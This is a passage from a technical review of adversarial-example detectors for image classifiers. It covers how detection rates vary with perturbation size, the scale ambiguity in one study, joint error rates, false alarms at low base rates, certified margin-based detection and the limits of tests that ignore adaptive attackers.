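Low confidence misses APGD-CE, whose images overlap in confidence with the most confident clean ones, and tail energy misses almost all FAB-T and Square Attack images. The AUROCs for tail energy are also somewhat favourable, because Rezaei chose the layers they come from, 7 and 18, for their good results against the two APGD attacks. At layer 2, all the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.65.

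A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 still missed most attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. With the threshold set to reject 2% of clean images, 75% of APGD-CE attacks on the 70-layer network succeeded, compared with 14% of APGD-T attacks.

In networks with adversarial training, confidence was the better signal, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.73, while the tail energies of clean and perturbed images overlapped strongly. Rezaei suggests that adversarial training changes the geometry of the features. A feature detector that works on one network may therefore fail on another with a similar design, and an engineer would have to test it again after retraining the classifier.

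## How does the detection rate change with the size of the perturbation?

Most studies test a detector at a single value of ε, or at one value per attack. Dymond and colleagues tested theirs at nine values, from 0.03 to 0.3, on all four outputs of their branched ResNet18. The detector scores an image by the distance from its features to those of its 50th nearest training image, and the attack is always FGSM. Only ε changes along each row of the tables below. Each entry is an AUROC averaged over repeated training runs.

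### Nine values of ε at four outputs

For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the results are:

| Output | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Branch 2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Branch 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
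| Final output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Detection improves at every output as the perturbation size ε increases, and it improves fastest at the first branch. That branch is the weakest at ε = 0.03 and the strongest at ε = 0.3, where it leads the final output by 0.08. It moves ahead at around ε = 0.13, but its lead there is only 0.02, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.03 between training runs.

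A likely reason is that early layers respond mostly to local patterns of pixels. A small FGSM step barely alters those patterns, but later layers amplify it because its direction is designed to change the class scores. At a large ε, the perturbation is itself a strong local pattern. The same network's results on images from other datasets fit this explanation. The first branch was the worst of the four at detecting those images, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.69, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 at the final output. Since the first branch is not generally good at recognising unfamiliar images, its success at ε = 0.3 probably comes from the noise.

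The network trained on CIFAR-100 behaves differently:

| Output | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Branch 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Branch 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Final output | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

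The first branch stays close to chance. Its AUROC peaks at 0.58 and is slightly lower for a perturbation three times as large. The second and third branches perform best over most of the range of perturbation sizes.

Another result from the paper suggests a possible cause. On photographs of textures, this network's first branch had an AUROC of 0.48, so it scored the textures as slightly more normal than ordinary CIFAR-100 images. The first branch of the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.69. FGSM at a large ε covers the whole picture with a fine pattern, and a branch that scores textures as normal may score this pattern as normal too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

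The two networks have the same design, branch positions and detector, so the best depth for detection depends on the training data as well as on ε. An engineer can't assume that an early branch will detect large perturbations and a late one small perturbations.

### Which scale does ε use?

Before an image enters the network, Dymond and colleagues normalise it. They subtract the average of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.20 for all three channels. FGSM can add its step either to the picture or to the normalised values. In the second case, the change in the picture is only about a fifth of the stated ε:

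$$0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.06 \approx \frac{15}{255}$$

The paper gives the normalisation factors but doesn't state whether the attack acts on the image before or after normalisation. *Progressive Intelligence for Low-Power Devices* (Dymond, 2024), a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment, doesn't state this either. The scale of ε is therefore uncertain, and the earlier figure of 77/255 for ε = 0.3 is correct only if the attack acts on the image before normalisation.

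| Stated ε | If it applies to the picture | If it applies to normalised values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8/255 | 1.5/255 |
| 0.10 | 26/255 | 5/255 |
| 0.30 | 77/255 | 15/255 |

The two readings lead to very different conclusions at 8/255, the budget that most other studies use. On the first reading, 8/255 is the leftmost column of the tables, where no AUROC on CIFAR-10 is above 0.63, so the detector is nearly useless. On the second, 8/255 corresponds to a stated ε of about 0.16, where the detector is moderately good, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87 for the first branch.

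The comparison with older detectors is also uncertain because their AUROCs at ε = 0.3 come from another study. If the two studies applied ε at different points, their perturbations differ in size by a factor of five.

The published formula also does not keep pixel values within the valid range. On the first reading, a value of 0.85 could rise to 1.15, which an ordinary image file cannot store. If the researchers left such values in, the large perturbations would be easier to detect than any an attacker could deliver in an ordinary image file.

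### From an AUROC to a detection rate

Dymond and colleagues give their ROC curves only as plots, but we can estimate detection rates from the AUROCs if we assume that the scores are normally distributed. We take the scores of clean images to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of perturbed images to have mean d and standard deviation 1.

A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of clean images. The detection rate is the share of perturbed images above it:

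$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To find d, take one random image of each kind and subtract the clean score from the perturbed one. The difference has mean d and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

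The table works through three values from the CIFAR-10 results.

| AUROC | Φ⁻¹(AUROC) | d | d − 1.645 | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.332 | 0.469 | −1.176 | 12% |
| 0.76 | 0.706 | 0.999 | −0.646 | 26% |
| 0.96 | 1.751 | 2.476 | 0.831 | 80% |

On this assumption, the detector misses about three out of four perturbed images even at an AUROC of 0.76. The detection rate is also far from linear in the AUROC. An increase in AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76 adds 14 percentage points to the detection rate, while an increase from 0.76 to 0.96 adds 54. The detection rate therefore rises later and more steeply with ε than the AUROC does.

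Applied to the best output at each ε, the conversion gives:

| Stated ε | CIFAR-10: best AUROC | Detection rate | CIFAR-100: best AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.63 | 12% | 0.59 | 9% |
| 0.07 | 0.71 | 19% | 0.69 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 26% | 0.77 | 27% |
| 0.17 | 0.87 | 48% | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.92 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.97 | 84% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic, because they assume the engineer knows ε in advance and can choose the best output for it. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate would rise from 8% at ε = 0.03 to 80% at ε = 0.3 using only the first branch, and from 12% to 51% using only the final output.

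The converted detection rates depend heavily on the assumption that the scores of clean and perturbed images are equally spread. At an AUROC of 0.76, that assumption gives a detection rate of 26%. The rate would be 49% if the scores of perturbed images were spread twice as widely as those of clean ones, and 4% if they were spread half as widely. The converted rates are useful for seeing how quickly detection falls as ε shrinks, but they can't replace measured rates.

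### The damage at middling values of ε

Dymond and colleagues accept that their detector doesn't work at low ε, but argue that this is tolerable because the classifier still does reasonably well there. The classifier does hold up when ε is small enough, but their results also show a range of ε where it already fails and the detector doesn't yet work.

The relevant figures come from the whole system, with its entropy check and its distance limit. An image counts as a success if it gets the correct label or if the system rejects it when the classifier would have mislabelled it. On CIFAR-10, the success rates are:

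| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit so high that the system rejects almost nothing | 93% | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| Limit at the 99th percentile, keeping 99% of the accuracy on clean images | 94% | 41% | 51% | 67% |

In the first row, almost all successes are correct labels, so the classifier mislabels about 70% of images at ε = 0.1. In the second row, the distance limit raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points at that ε, but by 43 points at ε = 0.3. Of the three perturbation sizes, the smallest does the most harm to the protected system, although the largest does far more harm to the unprotected classifier than one would expect from the AUROC tables alone. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector's design but could try different values of ε would settle on a fairly small one. The figures at ε = 0.3 vary widely between training runs,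 with a standard deviation of 13 points.

### Small perturbations can be detectable

The weak results at small ε are partly due to this detector. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) got much better detection with ε between 1/255 and 4/255. They attached a small convolutional network to a middle layer of a trained classifier. Unlike a branch, this network outputs the probability that the image is perturbed, rather than a class label. It learns from both perturbed and unperturbed images.

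Their first classifier was a 32-layer ResNet with 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They froze it, perturbed 45,000 training images with one attack, and trained the detector to distinguish the perturbed images from the originals. They repeated this for FGSM, a ten-step iterated version of FGSM, and DeepFool. They also tried versions of the iterated attack and DeepFool that limit the overall size of the change (the L2 distance) rather than the change to any single value.

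Larger values of ε generally lowered the classifier's accuracy and made the perturbations easier to detect. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that brought the classifier below 30% accuracy, and more than 90% of the time for those that brought it below 10%. The researchers judged all the perturbations invisible to people.

These percentages are accuracies on a test set with one perturbed copy of every clean image, and they don't translate into a single detection rate:

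$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

An accuracy of 80% could mean a detection rate of 80% with 20% false alarms, or 65% with 5%. Even 65% is far above the 12% estimated for Dymond and colleagues' best output at ε = 0.03. That perturbation size is at least 1.5/255 on either reading of their scale.

The training examples probably explain much of the difference. A distance rule counts deviations in every direction, so the ordinary variation of clean images in hundreds of directions can hide a small shift. For example, if clean images vary along 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, their squared distance from the average clean image is about 512, give or take 32. A perturbation that moves one feature by 3 adds an average of only 9 to the squared distance, giving an AUROC of about 0.58. A detector that has learned to use only that feature has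 an AUROC of 0.98, because the shift is three standard deviations.

The example shows how a perturbation can leave strong evidence in a layer and still be almost undetectable by a rule that adds up all the differences. However, real features are not independent, and the distance to the 50th neighbour behaves somewhat differently from the distance to the average.

Layer regression and the fused recovery and logit-layer score also did well at small ε, though neither was trained on perturbed images. Both compare parts of the network with each other, so much of the ordinary variation between images cancels out.

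### Training at one ε and testing at another

The performance of a detector trained on perturbed images may depend on the perturbation size ε used in training. Metzen and colleagues checked this by training detectors at one ε and testing them at another. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well on larger perturbations, but detectors trained at a large ε did not work well on smaller ones.

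A simple example explains the asymmetry. Suppose clean images have an average score of 0 and perturbed ones an average of 4. A detector trained on them will have a boundary near 2. If the attacker then uses a quarter of the perturbation and the average drops to 1, the detector will classify most of the perturbed images as clean. A detector trained on the weaker attack will have a boundary near 0.5, so it will also catch the strong perturbations, which score well above that. However, it will raise more false alarms because its boundary is closer to the clean images' scores.

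The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which used a VGG16 classifier, photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and ε values of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. Detection accuracy was at least 85% in all but one setting. The exception was an iterated attack that limited the overall change to 400, with pixel values on a 0-to-255 scale. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit allows a change of about 1 per value. The detector trained on this attack did no better than chance.

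A detector trained on the same attack at three times the size was right 78% of the time on the small perturbations, so they do leave usable evidence, which the detector trained on them had not learned to use. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimisation got stuck, and that another detector design or another place in the network might have worked. A poor result at small ε can therefore come from how the engineer built the detector. The test set had only 500 photographs, so small differences between settings mean little.

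On CIFAR-10, detection worked best from a middle position in the network for FGSM and the iterated attacks, but from a later position for DeepFool, which changes the image only as much as it needs to fool the classifier. In Dymond and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the later outputs also detected better at small ε.

### Why detection can fall as ε grows

We can expect the detection rate to rise with ε partly because, if doubling ε doubles the change in the features, it quadruples a squared error. Suppose a detector's reconstruction error on clean images has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so a threshold of 1.33 flags 5% of them. The detector then catches 13% of perturbed images when the perturbation adds 0.1 to the error, 64% when the perturbation is twice as large and adds 0.4, and nearly 100% when it is four times as large and adds 1.6.

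The evidence that perturbations grow inside the network does not by itself predict this rise. The reviewed version of *A Few Large Shifts* adds the direct comparison between perturbed images and their clean originals that the earlier evidence for its assumption lacked. It measures how much each step of the network amplifies the difference between the two:

$$A_k = \frac{\lVert h_{k+1}(x') - h_{k+1}(x)\rVert^2 / D_{k+1}}{\lVert h_k(x') - h_k(x)\rVert^2 / D_k}$$

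with D_k for the number of features in layer k. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The researchers compared this ratio with a limit that they had estimated from harmless alterations of the same kind of picture. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The low second figure is partly built in, because harmless alterations also set the limit. On average, a single step accounted for 70% of an attacked image's total amplification.

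The ratio measures how sharply the network reacts to a perturbation, regardless of the perturbation's size. If ε doubles and the change in every layer doubles with it, the ratio's numerator and denominator both grow fourfold, so the ratio stays the same. The amplification could therefore be just as uneven for a tiny perturbation as for a large one. But a detector in use has to reconstruct what the features should have been, and the errors in that reconstruction hide a small perturbation.

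*A Few Large Shifts* also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1 under four attacks. As ε grew, recovery testing, which uses the reconstruction error, generally improved, but logit-layer testing often got worse.

The formula for the logit-layer score offers an explanation. The score is the logarithm of the output's entropy times the change in the prediction under a mild transformation, divided by the change in the features. Take two classes, and a transformation that always reduces the predicted class's lead by 1 and changes the features by 1:

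| Image | Lead of the predicted class | Entropy | Change in the prediction | Logit-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, just past the boundary | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.775 | −0.7 |
| Clean | 3 | 0.19 | 0.028 | −5.2 |
| Perturbed, far past the boundary | 4 | 0.09 | 0.004 | −7.8 |

As ε grows and PGD pushes the image further into the wrong class, the score falls from −0.7 to −7.8. At −5.2, this test can't distinguish the perturbed image from a normal one. The fused score can detect some of the images that score below −5.2, but not those close to it.

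Detectors that use entropy or label changes between layers have a similar limit. Their scores depend on the image's position relative to a class boundary or on the layer where its label changes, and neither necessarily becomes more unusual as the perturbation grows.

### Size, success and type of attack

When ε grows, two things usually change together: the perturbations get larger, and more of them succeed. If s is the share of perturbed images that the classifier mislabels, the overall detection rate is a mixture:

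$$\text{TPR} = s\,T_{\text{success}} + (1 - s)\,T_{\text{fail}}$$

T_success is the detection rate for images that fooled the classifier, and T_fail is the rate for those that didn't. Suppose these are 90% and 10% at every perturbation size ε. The overall detection rate is then 26% at a small ε where 20% of attacks succeed, and 82% at a large ε where 90% succeed. The overall rate rises steeply even though the detector is no better at finding the images that fool the classifier.

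Dymond and colleagues' AUROCs include every perturbed image, whether or not the classifier mislabelled it, so some of the rise with ε could come from this effect. Fooling the classifier is not enough to make an image detectable, though, because their first branch on CIFAR-100 still detects almost nothing at ε = 0.3, where the classifier fails badly.

Many other studies, including those by Mumcu and Yilmaz and by Capelli and colleagues, count only successful attacks. This removes the harmless cases but introduces a bias at small ε, where attacks succeed mostly on images that were already close to a class boundary. The classifier tends to give such images low confidence and unstable labels even when they are clean. If they are then compared with all clean images, the detector is partly detecting that the originals were difficult. Metzen and colleagues' main tests avoid this bias because they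 include each perturbed image and its original, whether or not the attack succeeded.

The type of attack affects detection independently of ε. Capelli and colleagues found that the final output's confidence detected C&W attacks well but did no better than chance against PGD on VGG16, so no single curve of detection rate against ε could describe both attacks.

One way to compare attacks fairly is to match them by how much they reduce the classifier's accuracy instead of by ε. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues gave each attack the smallest ε that brought the classifier below 30% accuracy. Detectors trained on the iterated attack worked well on FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did not work well on the iterated attack. Since both attacks reduced accuracy by a similar amount, the difference comes from how each one changes the features. Taking more steps fits the perturbation more closely to the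 individual image and the classifier, and a detector trained only on the cruder FGSM perturbations does not detect it well.

On the ten ImageNet classes, the choice of training attack mattered even more. The table gives the detector's accuracy, with 50% as chance.

| Attack in the test | Detector trained on FGSM | Detector trained on DeepFool (largest single change limited) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 89% |
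| Iterated FGSM, largest single change limited | 84% | 89% |
| Iterated attack, overall change limited | 66% | 87% |
| DeepFool, largest single change limited | 80% | 91% |
| DeepFool, overall change limited | 61% | 81% |

The detector trained on DeepFool was at least as good as the other detector in every row, including on FGSM. The perturbation sizes differed, as the iterated attack with a limit on single changes used 2/255 and DeepFool could go up to 6/255. But size can't explain why the two detectors are 20 percentage points apart on the second version of DeepFool, because both were tested with the same classifier and the same perturbed images.

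## What do misses and false alarms amount to in use?

A miss does harm only when the classifier also mislabels the image, because someone then uses a wrong label without any warning. We can call the share of perturbed images that end this way the joint error rate, J. With s again for the share that the classifier mislabels and T_success for the detection rate among those images, it is

$$J = s\,(1 - T_{\text{success}})$$

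If an attack changes the label of 60% of images and the detector flags 90% of those, then J, the share of all images on which the attack succeeds undetected, is 6%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge their detector by this measure in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. An older review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), similarly plots an "effective" attack success rate with a detector in place.

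The formula needs the detection rate among successful attacks, but some studies give only the rate over all perturbed images. Using that rate instead assumes that the detector's flags are independent of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier mislabels 60% of perturbed images and the detector flags 60%. Under independence, J is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. But if every flag falls on a mislabelled image, J is zero, and if the flags cover all the correctly labelled images first, J is 40%. In general,

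$$\max(0,\; s - \text{TPR}) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(s,\; 1 - \text{TPR})$$

Mislabelled images can be easier or harder to detect than other perturbed images. A perturbation that changes the label may also move the features further from normal, which makes the image easier to detect. But PGD often gives an image a wrong label with high confidence, and a detector based on confidence is then most likely to miss the images mislabelled with the highest confidence. The only safe way to find J is to count the images that are both mislabelled and unflagged.

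### Does the classifier cope where the detector fails?

Dymond and colleagues reply that the classifier still performs adequately at small ε. In effect, they expect s to be low wherever T_success is low. But s depends on the attack as well as on ε, and they tested only FGSM.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) shows that a classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on which attack is used. At ε = 0.10, an undefended classifier for handwritten digits still labelled 91% of images correctly under FGSM but only 17% under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the figures were 48% and 30%. Someone who tested the digit classifier with FGSM alone would wrongly conclude that it is robust at this ε.

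On colour images, undefended networks fail at much smaller budgets. Under AutoAttack, Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet18 mislabelled most CIFAR-10 images at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and almost all at 4/255. Its accuracy against the strongest attack at 8/255 can't be any higher, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

An undefended classifier can still give most attacked images their original label if the perturbation budget is small enough. Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 with BIM and limited the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At an L2 budget of 0.1, BIM changed the label of 20.3% of the images. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows a change of about half a step out of 255 per value. At 0.5, or about 2.3 steps per value, BIM changed the label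 of 78.5%.

We can roughly estimate J for the smallest ε that Dymond and colleagues tested, 0.03, where the estimated detection rate was 12%. Depending on the scale they used, this ε means about 8/255 or 1.5/255 on the picture:

- At 8/255, AutoAttack makes an undefended network mislabel practically every image, so J would be about 88%.
- At 1.5/255, the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's network should lie between the 39.2% it had at 1/255 and the 6.5% it had at 2/255. J would then be between 54% and 82%.

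These estimates assume that the detector finds AutoAttack images as often as FGSM images, and that its flags are independent of the classifier's mistakes. They also use the accuracy of a different ResNet18. Even so, J is unlikely to be small.

The reply is more convincing for adversarially trained networks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 76.6% under five-step PGD at ε = 0.01 and 45.7% under twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. These figures appear to come from the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on FGSM images were 75% accurate under AutoAttack at 2/255, 62% at 4/255 and 0% at 10/255. The paper calls this failure catastrophic overfitting because the networks lose their robustness but stay highly accurate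 on clean images.

The reply therefore fails for undefended colour-image classifiers under strong iterative attacks, at any per-pixel budget that an ordinary image file can store. It holds for some networks under FGSM, and partly for adversarially trained networks when the budget is a few steps out of 255.

### Scoring the classifier and the detector together

Dymond and colleagues count their complete system as successful when it accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one. Its success rates give an upper bound on J. The table shows this bound, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 under FGSM, with the distance limit at the 99th percentile and 99% of the clean accuracy kept.

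| ε | Success rate | Upper limit on J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 40.5 | 59.5 |
| 0.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| 0.3 | 66.8 | 33.2 |

The success rate dips at ε = 0.1 because the classifier already fails there and the detector hardly works yet. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the classifier loses another 11 percentage points, but rejections add 21. Since the researchers tested only four values of ε here, the lowest point could lie on either side of 0.1.

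The last column is 100 minus the success rate. It is an upper limit on J because an image that is mislabelled and accepted always counts as a failure. Rejecting an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly is also a failure under the stated rule, so J could be somewhat lower. At ε = 0, there is no attack, and the 6.3% consists of ordinary errors.

The published numbers don't fully fit that rule. With a limit at the 90th percentile and a setting that keeps 90% of the clean accuracy, the success rate at ε = 0 is 96.9%. Under the stated rule, a system that has lost a tenth of its correct labels could reach at most about 91%. The researchers therefore seem to have counted at least some rejections of correctly labelled images as successes. If they counted all of them, the last column would be J. The paper's text is also more favourable than its table in places, giving a success rate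 of about 80% where the table has 66.8%.

Stricter limits raise the success rate at ε = 0.1 but lose many correct labels on clean images. A limit at the 95th percentile, which keeps 95% of the clean accuracy, raises the success rate from 40.5% to 58.5%. The setting that keeps 90% of the clean accuracy raises it to 71.2%, but J could still be as high as 29%.

The dip is deeper on CIFAR-100. With the 99th-percentile limit, the success rates are 73.5%, 18.4%, 31.4% and 51.0%. At ε = 0.1, the limit adds only about 4 points to the 14.2% that the system achieves with almost no rejections.

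Rejecting an image at an early branch also saves the computation of the remaining layers, which was the system's original purpose. The 99th-percentile limit saved at most 7% of the computation at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.3, compared with ordinary early exits at the same accuracy. The least cautious limit saved up to 40%. Half the images in these tests were perturbed; with no perturbed images, the 99th-percentile limit saved 1.4%. The operation counts appear to leave out the nearest-neighbour searches, because the published charts end near 550 million operations, roughly what the network alone needs.

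### When perturbed images are rare

Few real systems receive as many perturbed images as clean ones. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is perturbed and that the detector flags 5% of clean images by mistake. If π is the share of perturbed images, the share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{perturbed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The table shows the number of misses and false alarms among 100,000 images, of which 100 are perturbed. The two detection rates are the estimates for Dymond and colleagues' best output on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.3.

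| | Detection rate 12% | Detection rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images flagged | 12 | 80 |
| Clean images flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| Perturbed share of the unflagged images | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Even with the better detector, about 98% of alarms are false. Because 0.1% of all images were perturbed, an image that the weaker detector doesn't flag is hardly any safer than an unchecked one.

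A stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. If the scores of clean and perturbed images follow bell curves of equal width, as in the estimates above, the detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can flag only about one clean image in 9,000 for half of its flags to be right. At the threshold this requires, it finds 11% of the perturbed images instead of 80%.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after an image is flagged. Zhang and colleagues give three examples: a website sends a flagged upload to a human reviewer, an identity check asks for a second proof, and a self-driving car makes a safe stop. At a 5% false positive rate, a website with a million uploads a day would have to review about 50,000 clean ones. Asking one visitor in twenty for a second proof of identity may be acceptable. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would raise an average of 1.5 false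 alarms a second, and the car can't stop that often.

Some false alarms are useful because they flag unperturbed images that the classifier has mislabelled. In Katzir and Elovici's test on CIFAR-10, 30% to 40% of false alarms were of this kind. At that rate, 1,500 to 2,000 of the 4,995 false alarms here would keep a wrong label from being used. That is far more than the 12 or 80 perturbed images that the detector finds.

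The share of perturbed images can also rise suddenly, since an attacker decides when to send them and how many. If half of the incoming images are perturbed, 71% of the flags are correct at a detection rate of 12%, and 94% at a rate of 80%. An operator could also watch the total number of flags. For every 1,000 images, the weaker detector raises about 50 flags if all the images are clean, give or take 7 if they are unrelated, and about 85 if half are perturbed. The total can therefore reveal a large burst of attacks even though the detector misses most of the perturbed images, but it doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one image to get through.

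### Catching every attack at the cost of false alarms

The detectors discussed so far let the engineer fix the false positive rate, but their detection rate then falls at small ε. The detector by Zhang and colleagues is instead designed to catch every successful attack within a chosen perturbation budget, regardless of the resulting false positive rate.

It relies on the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the classifier's output can change for each unit of change in the image. Let q(x) be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε first has to use up the clean image's lead, and only what remains can become a lead for the wrong class. For a perturbed image x′ with a changed label, this gives

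$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - q(x)$$

If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the first term is 0.71. If the clean image had a lead of 0.3, the wrong class can lead by at most 0.41. The clean image's lead is unknown during detection, so the detector flags every image whose top class leads by less than 0.71. This rule catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever the attack method. But it also flags every clean image whose lead is below the threshold. On SortNet, a network designed to have an L of 1, it flagged 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5.

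For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful value of L, so the practical version estimates one for each image. It runs ten steps of BIM on the incoming image z, within the same budget, to get a second image z′. It then measures how far the lead of z's label has fallen:

$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{flag if} \quad q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\varepsilon$$

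q(z′) is negative if another class scores higher than z's label. Substituting the first formula into the second gives q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector flags an image exactly when the detector's own small attack removes the label's lead.

The detector flags an image if it finds a change within the budget ε that alters the label. The detection rate is high because a perturbed image lies within ε of its clean original, which has a different label, so such a change always exists. False alarms occur because the detector also flags a clean image whenever an attack on it could succeed.

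On handwritten digits, the practical version detected 100% of successful attacks by FGSM, PGD, BIM and C&W at every budget, so J was zero in these tests. The network was LeNet-5, a small classifier. The false positive rate stayed under 3% for budgets up to 0.2 and then rose steeply:

| L2 budget | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits flagged | 0.5% | 8% | 17% | 25.5% | 47% | 68% | 81% |

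If one image in 1,000 is a successful attack, about 17% of the detector's flags are correct at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but only 0.12% are correct at 3.0. A budget of 3.0 is large for a 28-by-28-pixel digit. Spread evenly, it allows each pixel to change by about 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale.

On CIFAR-10, the false alarms start at much smaller budgets and follow the classifier's weakness closely. The network is the same VGG16 as before:

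| L2 budget | Images whose label BIM changed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| 0.3 | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.5% | 92.7% |

The detector again found every BIM image that fooled the classifier. But at a budget of 0.5 it rejected almost everything, so the zero joint error rate has little practical value. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the detector with a limit on each pixel value, as in most of the other studies. At 1.5/255 it detected 99.5% of successful attacks but flagged 80% of clean images, and at 2/255 it detected 100% but flagged 90.5%.

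The rule also takes more computation than reading a branch's output, because the detector has to attack every incoming image. This took an average of 0.07 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a data-centre graphics card.

A more robust classifier reduces false alarms without any change to the detector. After adversarial training, VGG16's false positive rate at a budget of 0.5 fell from 92.7% to 29.8%, with a detection rate of 98.4% under PGD. On ImageNet, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had false positive rates of 2.8% to 25% for budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, compared with 9% to 55% for a ResNet-50. However, even a budget of 1.0, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each pixel value by less than one step out of 255.

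## Does detection hold up when the attacker knows the detector?

Almost all the detection rates so far come from attacks that ignored the detector, so they show it at its best.

Suppose that three altered versions of a dog photograph lie within ε, that the classifier labels all of them "cat", and that their suspicion scores are 2.1, 1.8 and 0.4. The detector's threshold is 1.0. PGD may well end at the version with 2.1, because nothing in it favours a low score, and the test then counts a detection. An attacker who wants a low score sends the version with 0.4. The detector therefore protects a clean image x only if

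$$\min_{x' \in A_\varepsilon(x)} s(x') > \tau$$

where A_ε(x) is the set of all images within ε of x that the classifier mislabels, s is the suspicion score and τ the threshold. An ordinary test checks one member of this set for each clean image. An adaptive test looks for the member with the lowest score, but the search can miss it, so even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on the share of images that the detector protects.

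When the attacker knows the detector, the effect of ε reverses. A larger ε gives the attacker more images to choose from and rules none out, so detection can't improve as ε grows if the attacker always finds the image with the lowest detector score. The AUROCs of Dymond and colleagues rose with ε because FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget without trying to evade the detector.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors and broke all of them. Nine years later, *GraphRectify* still reminds readers that detectors need testing against attacks that take them into account. Some developers now run such tests themselves.

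### Tests by the detectors' own developers

*A Few Large Shifts* tested its fused recovery and logit-layer score against an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 used Orthogonal-PGD, a version of PGD designed to fool a classifier and a detector together.

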